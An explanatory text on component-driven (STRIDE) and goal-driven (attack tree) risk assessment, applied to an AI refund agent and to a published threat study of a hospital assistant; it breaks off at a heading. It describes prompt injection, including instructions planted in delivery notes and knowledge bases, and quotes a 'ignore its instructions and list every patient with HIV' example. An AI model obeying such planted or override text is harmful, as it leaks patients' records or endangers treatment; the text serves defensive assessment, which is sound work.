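# Goal-driven risk assessment for AI systems

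## Two directions for assessing risk

A risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is, and how much damage it would do. There are two common ways to start. In a component-based assessment, the assessor lists the parts of the system and asks what could go wrong with each. In a goal-driven assessment, she first names the outcomes that the people affected could not accept, then works back to the events and attacks that could cause them. Both methods come from safety engineering and computer security, and are older than today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

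### The basic terms

A stakeholder is anyone the system can harm or who has something of value at stake in it, including people who never use it. Harm is damage to something a stakeholder values, such as money, health or privacy. Burnap (2021), in *Risk Management & Governance*, also defines risk in terms of value, as the possibility that events or human actions affect what people value. An unacceptable outcome is a result that the assessment is meant to prevent. Different authors call it a goal, a loss, a harm or a catastrophic outcome.

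A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, with or without an attacker. A threat is a way someone could violate the system's security, stated without the details of a particular attack. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the threat possible. Suppose a shop's website shows an order to anyone who types its number into the address bar. The threat is that someone reads another customer's order, and the vulnerability is the missing login check. The attack is typing one number after another. Usage varies, though. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a 2012 manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts human error, equipment failure and natural disasters among the sources of threats.

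Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and impact is how bad it would be. NIST splits likelihood into the chance that someone attempts an attack (or that an accident begins) within a stated period, and the chance that harm follows once it has begun. Risk is a function of likelihood and impact.

### Starting from the parts

The best-known component-based method in software security is threat modelling with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, describe how Microsoft used it. The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element:

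- processes, the programs that do the work;
- data stores, such as files and databases;
- data flows, the arrows along which data move;
- interactors, the people and outside services at the edges of the system.

She then adds trust boundaries, dotted lines that separate what the system's owner trusts from what the owner does not. Hernan and colleagues say these boundaries may be the most subjective part of the drawing.

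Next she goes through the diagram element by element with the six categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Poses as another user or program | Authentication |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Acts, then plausibly denies it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Reads what others should keep private | Confidentiality |
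| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains powers that the owner did not grant | Authorization |

All six threat types apply to a process. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, while spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. For each threat, the analyst picks a safeguard, which is any measure that makes the outcome less likely or less harmful. She repeats the analysis until the remaining threats seem tolerable.

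The attraction of a checklist is coverage. Without one, as Hernan and colleagues point out, a threat model contains only what the analyst happens to remember that day. Using the method, a consultant writing in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) found insecure design in every customer engagement over about nine months. But Hernan and colleagues concede that nobody can yet prove a system safe by showing that each part is safe. Threats often appear only when systems are connected, because the connection breaks an assumption that one of them relied on.

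### Starting from the goal

An attack tree works in the opposite direction, starting from something an attacker wants to achieve. This goal is the root, at the top of the tree. The ways of achieving it are below, and each becomes a smaller goal with its own branches. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a physical safe. To open it, a thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation in advance. Any one of these is enough, so they sit under an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires the thief to listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. Both steps are necessary, so they sit under an AND node. An attack path is a route from the bottom of the tree to the root that satisfies every AND node along the way.

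Analysts can attach values to the lowest nodes and carry them upward. If the value is simply "possible" or "impossible", an OR node is possible when at least one of its children is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If the value is the attacker's cost, the rules are:

- cost of an OR node = the cost of its cheapest child;
- cost of an AND node = the sum of its children's costs.

Under the first rule, a safeguard on one branch raises the cost of an attack by no more than the gap between that branch and the next cheapest one. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe the owner for $20,000. Paying the owner more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because a thief would switch to the next cheapest method, presumably hiring thugs to make threats.

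Trees can also help people look beyond the part that everybody worries about. Schneier drew one for PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail, with reading an encrypted message as the root. Users argued about how long the encryption key should be, but on the tree, breaking the encryption was among the least worthwhile attacks, and recording the victim's keystrokes was far easier. The method's weakness is that people have to imagine both the roots and the branches. Schneier's remedy is to have other people add to the tree in turn, possibly for months.

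### A refund agent, assessed both ways

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle customer service. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can trigger actions as well as appear on a screen. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it receives. The shop's agent can read orders and issue refunds. Refunds of up to $50 go through at once, and an employee must approve anything larger. Each order includes a delivery note that the customer wrote at checkout, such as "leave it with the neighbour".

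A component-based assessment begins with the diagram. One trust boundary separates the customer from everything the shop runs, and a second separates the shop from the company that processes its payments. The assessor goes through the elements and produces a list like this one.

| Part | Categories that apply | Threats on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Spoofing, repudiation | Someone logs in as another customer; a customer denies having asked for a refund |
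| Chat messages | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Someone reads or alters messages in transit, or floods the channel |
| Agent | All six | A customer gets the agent to exceed its authority; the agent reveals another person's order |
| Order database | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Someone changes a delivery status, or copies customers' addresses |
| Chat log | Tampering, disclosure, denial of service | Employees with no need to do so read old conversations; someone deletes the trace of a refund |
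| Refund tool | All six | Another program poses as the agent and requests refunds |
| Payment company | Spoofing, repudiation | Someone poses as the company and collects card details |

For the goal-driven assessment, suppose the shop's managers say that the outcome they cannot accept is paying out refunds they do not owe. Seen from the attacker's side, that gives the root of a tree, here in outline form:

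- Obtain a refund that the shop does not owe (OR)
  - Take over someone else's order (AND)
    - Log in as that customer
    - Have the refund sent to a different card
  - Plant an instruction for the agent (AND)
    - Put the instruction where the agent will read it (OR)
      - Type it into the chat
      - Write it in the delivery note at checkout
    - Get the agent to follow it
    - Get the refund through without an employee's approval
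  - Make a false claim on a real order (AND)
    - Tell the agent that several items arrived broken
    - Claim for them one at a time, so that each refund stays under $50
  - Send requests straight to the refund tool, bypassing the agent

The inventory and the tree overlap substantially. Both include stolen logins and direct calls to the refund tool, but only the inventory includes the chat log. The tree omits the log because nobody needs to read old conversations to get a refund, yet the log holds addresses and complaints that customers would not want strangers to see. The inventory includes it because the analyst checks every data store for disclosure. A second tree with "a stranger learns where I live" at its root would also have included it. A customer might well have suggested that root, but the managers did not, so it matters whom the assessor consults.

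The split claim appears only in the tree. The customer is who she says she is and changes no data without permission, and the agent has the authority to issue each refund. None of the six properties in the STRIDE table fails, and every part works as its designer intended, but the shop still loses the money. An experienced analyst might think of the trick while filling in the inventory, but nothing in the procedure would lead her to it, because the loss results from the combination of a limit on single refunds and a customer who can ask again.

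### Text that acts as an instruction

The planted instruction is an example of prompt injection, in which someone without the authority to direct the model puts text into its input and the model follows that text as an order. The attacker can type the text into the chat or leave it in a document, web page or database record that the agent will read later, perhaps while serving someone else.

This works because a language model receives the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and the order record as one stretch of text. Developers train models to give the standing instructions priority, but this learned tendency can fail. Conventional software has a firmer remedy for database injection, a similar problem in which an attacker types a database command into a form. Because a database, unlike a language model, can receive commands and data through separate channels, the programmer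 can ensure that it never runs the customer's data as a command.

This is awkward for the data-flow diagram because the arrow from the order database to the agent lies wholly inside the shop's trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar internal flow in an ordinary sales system. A strict theorist would ignore it and a cautious practitioner would check it, they write, but the flow that crosses the internet deserves more of the effort. That ranking can mislead with the refund agent, because the delivery note crossed the boundary days earlier as harmless data and becomes an instruction only when the agent reads it. The database is now a source of commands, so the trust boundary no longer separates the customer's influence from the shop's systems.

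Larger systems have more such places. Many use an orchestrator, a program (sometimes a language model) that divides a task among several models and tools and passes text between them. An instruction that enters through one agent can reach another with wider permissions.

STRIDE can classify the result of prompt injection as elevation of privilege. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), the memo that introduced the six STRIDE categories, lists untrusted data running as code inside a trusted process as a sign of elevation of privilege, which is a fair description of prompt injection. The difficulty comes earlier, when the analyst has to decide where the trust boundary goes and which text counts as data.

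### Where the two directions come from

The backward direction is older. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis to study the launch control system of the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. A fault tree has an accident, such as an unintended launch, at its root. Below it are the failures that could combine to cause the accident, joined by AND and OR gates. These failures need not involve an attacker. Safety engineers still use fault trees, alongside later methods such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which also starts from losses.

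Computer security got its two standard tools in 1999. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote their STRIDE memo for Microsoft's product teams that April. It appeared in an internal journal and, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public view for more than a decade. Schneier's article on attack trees came out that December in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, though Schneier had filed a patent application on the idea in 1996. An attack tree is in effect a fault tree with an adversary in it. The risks have to be calculated differently because a thief who can no longer afford a bribe tries something else, whereas repairing a broken valve doesn't make it more likely to fail in another way.

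### What official guidance recommends

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to use both "component driven and system driven perspectives on risk". The second term is close to goal-driven but a little wider. Mackay explains in *Cyber risk assessment in a post IS1 world* that a system-driven assessment starts from the system's purpose, and the analyst then studies how the parts interact. Burnap adds that it includes deciding in advance what the system must not do. According to NCSC advice that Burnap reproduces, component-driven methods suit individual technical parts and simpler systems with well-understood connections. System-driven methods suit breaches that emerge from many interacting parts or have no single point of failure, and they can begin before the design is settled. They may also cost more, so Burnap would keep them for systems that are truly complex.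 The number of parts is a poor guide to which method the refund agent needs, because the agent has fewer elements than most office networks, yet the split claim and the delivery note are both failures of interaction.

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard for managing information security risk, makes a similar distinction. *ISO/IEC 27005:2022*, a summary of the changes by the training and certification body PECB, describes an asset-based approach, which examines assets, threats and vulnerabilities in detail, and an event-based approach, which builds broad scenarios from the sources of risk and their goals. According to PECB, analysts use the event-based approach to establish how severe a scenario's consequences would be, and the asset-based approach to judge its likelihood and choose specific measures against it.

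According to NIST, an assessor can start with threats, with vulnerabilities, or with impacts and critical assets. The last is the closest to a goal-driven assessment. NIST warns that the starting point can bias the result and cause some risks to be missed, even though all three approaches involve the same factors and the same tasks in a different order. It therefore recommends repeating the analysis from a second starting point. It also advises against pairing each threat with a single vulnerability. Most harm results from a series of events, and an attacker can exploit some weaknesses only after exploiting others, so analyzing how weaknesses combine is more useful than assessing each one alone.

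## A hospital assistant examined component by component

NIST's advice to repeat an analysis from a second starting point is easiest to judge when the same people assess one system both ways. Two security researchers, Nagaraja and Bahsi, did this with a hospital assistant, an AI system that uses health records to answer questions from patients and clinicians. They started with its components in 2025, applying STRIDE to the assistant's design in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, and later built attack trees from the resulting catalogue of threats. They worked from a diagram and did not try any of the attacks on a running system.

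### Five components and one question

The design follows openCHA, an open-source health agent that Abbasian, Azimi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Conversational Health Agents*. It has five components:

- the web application, where users type questions and read the answers;
- the healthcare platform, which keeps patients' records in a database;
- the orchestrator, made up of a task planner that works out the steps, a task executor that carries them out, and a data pipeline that stores intermediate results;
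- external resources, which are a translator, a medical knowledge base and a set of analysis models, all outside the hospital's control;
- the language model, along with one process that installs new versions of it and another that monitors its performance.

openCHA sends its requests to another company's language model over the internet and treats the platform with the patient data as an outside source. Nagaraja and Bahsi moved both inside the hospital's own system to protect the records. Their hospital runs a ready-made model, such as one from the French company Mistral, and does not train it any further.

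One of openCHA's demonstration questions asks for the stress level of "Patient 5" on August 29, 2020, and Abbasian and colleagues tried it in English and in Spanish. In the hospital version, a clinician's question in Spanish would travel roughly like this:

1. The web application passes the question to the task executor.
2. The executor sends the text to the translator and gets an English version back.
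3. The task planner asks the language model for a plan. (In openCHA the model can draft three plans, list the pros and cons of each, and pick one.) The plan here is to fetch the patient's pulse recording from a smartwatch, measure how the heart rate varies, and estimate stress from that.
4. The executor gets the recording from the healthcare platform, sends it to an outside analysis model, and saves the intermediate results in the data pipeline.
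5. The planner either requests another step or has the language model write the answer.
6. The answer goes back to the clinician through the translator and the web application, while the monitoring process logs the model's activity.

In step 4, a patient's data leaves the hospital. Bringing the records platform inside the system does not prevent this. Anyone who traces the data flows can see the problem before coding begins.

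### Drawing the boundaries

The full diagram has 49 elements: five entities (another name for interactors), 33 data flows, seven processes and four data stores. The researchers also drew eight trust boundaries.

| Boundary | What is inside | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Patient or clinician | Questions to the web application |
| Healthcare platform | Platform, patient database | Requests from the web application and task executor |
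| External resources | Translator, knowledge base, analysis models | Exchanges with the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Task executor, task planner, data pipeline | Exchanges with the other main components |
| Language model interaction | Language model | Everything the model receives and produces |
| External communication | Outside repository that supplies the model | New model versions |
| Model management | Installation process, store of model versions | Data from the repository or the language model |
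| Logging and metrics | Monitoring process, log store | Records of the model's activity |

The clinician's question touches six of the eight. The other two matter only when the hospital installs a new version of the model.

Nagaraja and Bahsi treat every flow across a boundary as a possible attack route. They generally trust whatever stays inside a boundary, but not always. For example, they analyze threats to the data pipeline, which is inside the orchestrator's boundary.

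The boundary around the language model partly solves the refund agent's problem with the delivery note. A doctored passage from the hospital's knowledge base could sit in the data pipeline, as the note did in the order database, but it has to cross another boundary to reach the model, so the analyst has a second chance to question it. She still has no reliable way to separate an instruction from a medical fact in the same passage.

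How the analyst draws a part also affects which threats she looks for. The researchers considered drawing the language model as a data store, which would have meant checking four of the six STRIDE categories: tampering, repudiation, information disclosure and denial of service. Their version of the checklist applies repudiation to data stores because someone who deletes a log can deny what it recorded. They instead drew the model as a process, since it acts on what it receives, and this added spoofing and elevation of privilege. Had they kept openCHA's arrangement, the model would have been an entity, and the main threats to check would have been spoofing and repudiation. The hospital would hardly have been safer, because that arrangement would have brought new risks, such as a stolen access key or a fake server posing as the model.

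### Where the threats come from

STRIDE is a list of categories, so the analyst still has to know which attacks exist. The researchers took attacks on AI mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups attackers' methods, called techniques, by the aim they serve. Their second source was the Top 10 for large language model applications, a list from the software security foundation OWASP. They also added conventional attacks on networks and software.

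The two AI sources overlap. Seven of the ten OWASP entries had a direct match in ATLAS. Of the other three, the researchers added two to their catalogue:

- insecure output handling, where the system passes on the model's text without checking it;
- excessive agency, where the model has more power to act than it needs.

The study leaves out overreliance because it assumes the model's answers are trustworthy. That is a large omission for a hospital. If the model invents a wrong dose without an attacker's help and a nurse gives it, the patient is harmed just as they would be in an attack, but the inventory has no row for it. The study also excludes the poisoning of training data, which it leaves to contracts with the model's supplier, and does not attempt a full privacy analysis.

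The threats fall into three families:

- Conventional cyber threats target the infrastructure. Examples are malware, stolen passwords and floods of requests that make a service unavailable.
- Adversarial machine-learning threats target the model itself. An attacker might rebuild a copy of it from its answers, or recover private information from its training data.
- Conversational threats work through the text that users and outside sources feed to the model. Prompt injection is the main example.

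An attacker can combine threats from different families, perhaps by stealing a password to get near the model and then attacking the model. The families also overlap. The study classifies overloading the model's resources as an adversarial threat, but overloading it with prompts that need heavy computation as a conversational one. The labels help a manager decide which specialist to call, but counting the threats in each family would mean little.

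An inventory like this also goes out of date quickly. The researchers consulted ATLAS and the OWASP list in October 2024. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS had 66 techniques by September 2025, and an entry that the study uses, "LLM Plugin Compromise", had become "AI Agent Tool Invocation". CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* puts the number of techniques at about 101 by May 2026. By then MITRE had also moved to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Excessive agency, eighth on the OWASP list that the study used, is third in the 2026 edition, according to a security executive quoted by OWASP (2026). A hospital using the inventory today would have to check its elements again against the new lists.

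### What the inventory looks like

Applied to 49 elements, the checklist gives up to 167 pairings of an element with a STRIDE category. To save space, the paper works through one element of each type: the user, the flow from the user to the web application, the data pipeline and the language model. These four account for 15 of the pairings. The rows below come from the paper's table of selected threats and are slightly reworded.

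| Family | Element | Threat | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | User | Browser session hijacking | Weak session management lets an attacker intercept the token that keeps a user logged in, and pose as that user |
| Conventional | Flow from user to web application | Man-in-the-middle attack | An attacker intercepts and alters unencrypted messages, exposing sensitive data and possibly misguiding treatment |
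| Conventional | Data pipeline | Data manipulation | Weak access controls let an attacker change stored data, which affects decisions about care |
| Adversarial | Language model | Model version spoofing | An attacker delivers a fake update, and the compromised model gives inaccurate advice |
| Adversarial | Language model | Insecure output handling | The system does not clean the model's output, so an attacker can use it to inject malicious scripts |
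| Conversational | Flow from user to web application | Prompt injection (jailbreak) | Weak input checks let an attacker manipulate prompts, which may produce unsafe medical advice |
| Conversational | Language model | Indirect prompt injection | An attacker manipulates external sources to inject harmful prompts, and the model gives inaccurate answers |

An engineer can turn most of these rows into design requirements. The man-in-the-middle row becomes a requirement to encrypt traffic between the browser and the web application, and the spoofed update row becomes a requirement to check that each new version came from the supplier. To address insecure output handling, the web application should treat the model's text as untrusted input. Each row is attached to an element, so it is usually clear which team has to do the work.

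Prompt injection appears at two places in the diagram, so at least two places need defending. Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest putting input filters between the user and the web application, and training the model further to reject improper prompts. They point out that security staff would handle the filters and data scientists the training, and that these groups often work separately. The further training is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the hospital does none, so the hospital might have to ask its supplier to do it. A filter on users' questions also wouldn't stop an indirect injection, which arrives through the translator or the knowledge base.

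### What the method does well

The checklist covers the hospital's store of model versions, which, like the shop's chat log, is easy to overlook. But the paper gives detailed results for only four of the 49 elements, so it demonstrates the method better than the method's coverage.

Other people can follow the same steps. *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* adapts STRIDE to another healthcare system built on machine learning. A teaching exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has students do much the same for a fictional Indian platform with the records of ten million patients. They number every element, draw a trust boundary between the platform's AI agent and each tool it uses, and apply STRIDE. Researchers have used controlled studies of STRIDE to examine a separate question, whether two teams would come up with the same threats.

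The link between each threat and a place in the design is probably the most useful feature. When the hospital replaces its translator, an engineer can start with the rows for that entity and its flows and skip most of the others, which she couldn't do with a general list of AI risks.

### Trying to rate the threats

The teaching exercise also asks students to rate each threat high, medium or low. In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) doubt that lists of this kind can support such ratings, and they include their own earlier work in the criticism. They call the listed threats "abstract and vague". Without an attack scenario, an assessor has trouble judging how likely a threat is, and because the analyst finds threats one component at a time, it is hard to see what final harm each would cause. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and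 Bahsi (2026) add that such lists do not show how separate threats join into a path from an entry point to the attacker's goal. Knowing these paths helps in choosing safeguards, because many safeguards protect points that several paths share, such as the login.

To rate the likelihood of indirect prompt injection, an assessor needs to know which external source the attacker would manipulate and whether the task executor checks the text it retrieves. The source matters because a drug database that only its publisher can edit is a much harder target than a public web page. ATLAS can help a little, since MITRE now labels techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, depending on whether the evidence comes from research, a realistic exercise or a real attack. But those labels describe the technique in general, and this hospital's knowledge base may be easier or harder to corrupt than most.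 The OWASP ranking has a similar limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection is first on the 2026 list even though recorded incidents are relatively few.

Impact is no easier to rate, because "inaccurate answers" could mean the wrong visiting hours or a dangerous prescription. In their goal-driven paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi rewrite the threat as a sequence in which the system uses outside text without cleaning it, an attacker hides an instruction in that text, and the model recommends a drug that the patient should not take. An assessor can investigate each step. Some of the inventory's vagueness comes from fitting the threat into a table row. The text of the 2025 study mentions a manipulated knowledge base that leads to bad medical recommendations.

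The man-in-the-middle row works better because it names one flow and one weakness. An engineer can check whether the web application enforces encryption and, if it does, rate the likelihood as low without drawing a tree. Impact is harder to rate because a single rating would have to cover two outcomes. An attacker breaches a patient's privacy just by reading her message. To change her treatment, he has to alter the message without anyone noticing, the model has to give a harmful answer, and someone has to act on it.

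## The same hospital assistant assessed from three attacker goals

An assessor who fixes the outcome first has only one kind of consequence to rate at a time. Nagaraja and Bahsi took this approach in their goal-driven study of the same hospital assistant, which they presented at a security workshop in December 2025 and posted online in March 2026. They start from three goals that an attacker might have:

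- intervening in medical procedures, so that patients get a harmful diagnosis or treatment;
- leaking electronic health records;
- disrupting access to the records or to the assistant.

The researchers use "goal" to mean an unacceptable outcome, seen from the attacker's side. They drew an attack tree for each goal and filled it with threats from their 2025 catalogue. They then derived four risks from the first tree and scored them.

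Separating the goals helps because one technique can serve several of them. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives an example of prompt injection used to obtain records, in which a user tells a hospital's model to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. A user could also inject a prompt telling the model to recommend a patient's immediate discharge. That harm is medical, and a hospital would rate it differently.

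Nagaraja and Bahsi also changed one assumption, so the hospital may now fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on its own data. This gives attackers another way to compromise the model.

### From a threat to a scenario

The study restates each threat in three parts. A precondition is something that must be true before the attacker can try the attack. The execution is what the attacker then does, and the final impact is the result for the hospital or the patient.

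For example, the inventory might list "tampering with the orchestrator". In the new form, the precondition is that the orchestrator accepts changes to its task list without checking them. In the execution, someone deletes the allergy screening from that list, and the final impact is that a patient gets a drug she is allergic to. A security engineer can check the precondition, and a doctor can judge how bad the impact would be.

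Writing out the preconditions also shows where threats overlap. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that indirect prompt injection and poisoning of the medical knowledge base both require a system that uses outside text without cleaning it. One safeguard may not stop both, though, because a filter that removes hidden instructions would let through a wrong dose stated as an ordinary fact.

### Five ways to interfere with treatment

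The tree for the first goal has five main branches under an OR node, so an attacker needs only one of them.

| Branch | Precondition | Execution | Example of the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The attacker can influence what the model reads | Gives the model a harmful instruction | The assistant recommends immediate discharge |
| Session mismanagement | The system checks logins poorly, or fails to keep conversations apart or clear old ones | Takes over a conversation | False information in the assistant's memory changes later advice |
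| Orchestration errors | The orchestrator accepts tasks or stored data unchecked | Adds, reorders or misdirects tasks | Treatment goes ahead without allergy screening |
| Model tampering | The attacker can reach the model's files, and nobody verifies them | Corrupts, replaces or copies the model | The model misdiagnoses certain patients |
| Interception of the web session | The attacker controls part of the network | Alters messages between the user and the web application | "Acetaminophen" becomes "ibuprofen" |

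For prompt injection, the attacker first needs control of the channel that carries prompts to the model. He can steal a user's login, infect a user's device, find a leaked access key or intercept traffic. He may also be an authorised user, so anyone with a patient account could have this control. He can then write his malicious instruction openly, disguise it with unusual characters, or pass it through the translator, the knowledge base or a compromised tool.

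This order doesn't suit indirect injection very well. Someone who plants an instruction on a medical web page that the knowledge base later copies doesn't need a hospital login or access to the hospital's network. Anyone reading the branch literally might conclude that strong logins and encrypted traffic would stop this attacker. The 2025 study allowed for instructions planted in public sources, so the gap seems to come from how the tree groups its preconditions.

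A session is a continuing conversation between a user and the assistant, including what the orchestrator keeps in memory from earlier turns. In session hijacking, the attacker steals the token that identifies a logged-in user. In session fixation, he plants a session identifier and waits for the victim to use it. Either way, he can leave text in memory that steers the model's later answers.

Attacks on the orchestrator can change a patient's care without access to the model. An attacker can add or rearrange tasks, corrupt the intermediate results that the orchestrator stores, or pose as a trusted tool and return false data. These attacks usually require access to the hospital's internal network or to the software that manages its AI systems.

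Model tampering includes the clearest AND node in the tree, which is poisoning the model. The attacker needs access to the training data, the hospital must have a round of training scheduled, and its checks on the data must be weak. Replacing the model requires a substitute that behaves normally most of the time. Extraction, the third kind of tampering, fits this goal poorly because copying a model doesn't change anyone's treatment. At most, it helps the attacker prepare another attack, since some attacks require knowledge of the model's internal parameters.

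Interception appears twice, as its own branch and as a means of prompt injection. An attacker who swaps one drug name for another in an intercepted message is using the separate branch, while one who adds an instruction to the message is injecting a prompt.

### The two scales

A risk score in the study is likelihood multiplied by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
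|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare: needs insider access or rare conditions | Negligible: no clinical harm, only effects on the interface or workflow |
| 2 | Unlikely: needs effort, stealth or a partial misconfiguration | Minor: a few non-critical patients, who recover easily |
| 3 | Possible: feasible with moderate effort or misconfigurations | Moderate: recoverable harm to one patient |
| 4 | Likely: known techniques exist, against moderate safeguards | Major: serious harm to one patient or moderate harm to many |
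| 5 | Almost certain: trivial, or already seen in the field | Catastrophic: life-threatening harm or failure of the whole system |

Nagaraja and Bahsi cite a University of Cambridge toolkit for assessing the safety of health services. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Annex 4* describes its method as a way for staff to think through what could go wrong in anything from a care pathway to a new ward, so it was not designed with attackers in mind. The ten labels also match those in *Model matrix* (2026), a scoring guide from Britain's National Patient Safety Agency. In that guide, a likelihood score normally describes how often something happens. A hospital can use its own records to estimate how often falls happen on a ward, but it has no comparable record of attacks on an assistant that nobody has built yet.

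The goal-driven study instead estimates likelihood from two factors. The first is the domain knowledge ("business rule knowledge" in the paper) that the attacker would need, such as the order in which clinicians test, diagnose and prescribe. The second is technical complexity, the effort and skill that the attack requires.

| Attack path | Domain knowledge | Technical complexity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
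| Prompt injection | Low | Low | 4 |
| Session mismanagement | Medium | Medium | 3–4 |
| Interception of the web session | Low | Medium | 3 |
| Orchestration errors | High | Medium to high | 2–3 |
| Model tampering | Medium | High | 2–3 |

Where there is a range, the higher figure is for an insider, such as a developer who can edit the orchestrator's settings. This fits poorly with the general scale, which gives a 1 to attacks that need insider access. Both approaches are reasonable, because an attack that only insiders can carry out is rare, since there are few insiders, but easy for those few. An assessor has to decide whether the score should reflect how rare the attack is or how easy it is for an insider. Otherwise, two teams could score the same attack 1 and 3.

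In NIST's terms, the factors also mostly help estimate the chance that an attempt leads to harm, and help little in estimating the chance that anyone makes an attempt. Experiments have the same limit. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, obtained unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with models available at the time. That supports a high score for ease, but the attacker had already reached the prompt in every conversation.

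### Four risks and their scores

"Intervening in medical procedures" is too broad to rate as a single outcome, so Nagaraja and Bahsi divide it into four risks.

| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendations | 4 × 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| Mixing of different patients' contexts | 3 × 3 | 9 |

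The NPSA classes scores from 15 to 25 as extreme and from 8 to 12 as high, so misdiagnosis and corrupted medication would be extreme risks and the other two would be high risks.

Several attack paths can lead to the same risk. Nagaraja and Bahsi assign the risk the likelihood of its most feasible path instead of averaging across paths. This makes sense for an OR node, because adding a difficult path doesn't make the easy one harder. For misdiagnosis, the most feasible path is direct prompt injection, which has a likelihood score of 4. The attacker needs no medical training to tell the model to override its earlier reasoning. The impact score is 5 because a missed stroke, sepsis or cancer can kill a patient.

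The rule also limits how far one safeguard can lower the score. If the hospital protected its prompts well enough to reduce the prompt injection score to 2, interception would still score 3. The risk of misdiagnosis would fall only from 20 to 15, which is still extreme on the NPSA's bands.

The rule fits unauthorised procedures less neatly. An attacker might inject an instruction to proceed to imaging, but to get the scan carried out he would usually also have to exploit weak controls in the orchestrator, perhaps by skipping an approval step. The study sets the likelihood at 3 by "balancing" the ease of the injection against the difficulty of the orchestration attack. But if both steps are necessary, the attack can be no easier than the harder step. The table gives orchestration errors a 2 for an outsider and a 3 for an insider, so the risk score would be 8 or 12. If the injection alone were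 enough, it would be 16. In publishing a score of 12, the study seems to assume an insider or an orchestrator with poor checks.

The example for corrupted medication is an instruction to ignore an allergy warning and continue with penicillin. The likelihood is again 4 because the attack uses prompt injection. The impact score, also 4, is easier to dispute. Nagaraja and Bahsi mention hospital admission and delayed recovery, but a severe allergic reaction or an overdose of a heart drug can also kill. A doctor thinking of those cases might choose 5, which would make the risk level 20, the same as for misdiagnosis.

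The last risk is that information from one patient's session enters another's, and the assistant suggests tests based on the wrong medical history. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate it lower because it depends on a misconfiguration or an insider and generally affects single interactions that staff can often correct. The leak also exposes a patient's private information, but that harm belongs under the second goal, so the rating of 9 covers only part of the damage.

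Multiplying these numbers assumes that a successful attack leads to the harm named in the risk. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested that link in *MPIB* by grading 13 models' answers to medical prompt injections on a severity scale from 0 to 4. The share of answers that were at least moderately harmful could differ widely from the share that were severely harmful, and defences that reduced the first share did not always reduce the second. A likelihood score of 4 for prompt injection therefore can't be reused as the score for a life-threatening misdiagnosis.

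### Direct, indirect and situational paths

The study also labels each path by how it contributes to a risk. A direct path causes the outcome immediately, as when an attacker corrupts the model's files and the model fails to load. An indirect path works through a side effect. For example, a prompt that makes the model generate text without stopping can fill the task queue until nobody else gets an answer. A situational path works only in unusual conditions, such as a routing fault that occurs when two particular agents run together.

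These labels are separate from direct and indirect prompt injection, which differ in how the instruction reaches the model. An indirect prompt injection can be a direct path to harm if the model reads a planted instruction and immediately recommends the wrong drug.

| Branch | Misdiagnosis | Unauthorised procedures | Corrupted medication | Mixed contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Direct | Direct | Direct | Not listed |
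| Model tampering | Direct | Indirect | Direct | Not listed |
| Orchestration errors | Indirect | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| Interception | Indirect | Indirect | Direct | Direct |
| Session mismanagement | Situational | Situational | Indirect | Direct |

The same branch can be labelled direct for one risk and indirect for another. Tampering with the model is enough to cause a misdiagnosis, but it leads to an unauthorised procedure only if another part of the system acts on the corrupted output. Interception is indirect for misdiagnosis and direct for medication, presumably because an attacker can change a drug's name in transit, whereas a changed symptom does harm only after the model uses it to make a diagnosis.

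Nagaraja and Bahsi use the labels when they judge likelihood because direct paths tend to be easier. They also suggest that direct paths often need more urgent defences. However, model tampering is a direct path to misdiagnosis but scores just 2 or 3, because few attackers can reach the model's files.

### How far the assessment starts from harm

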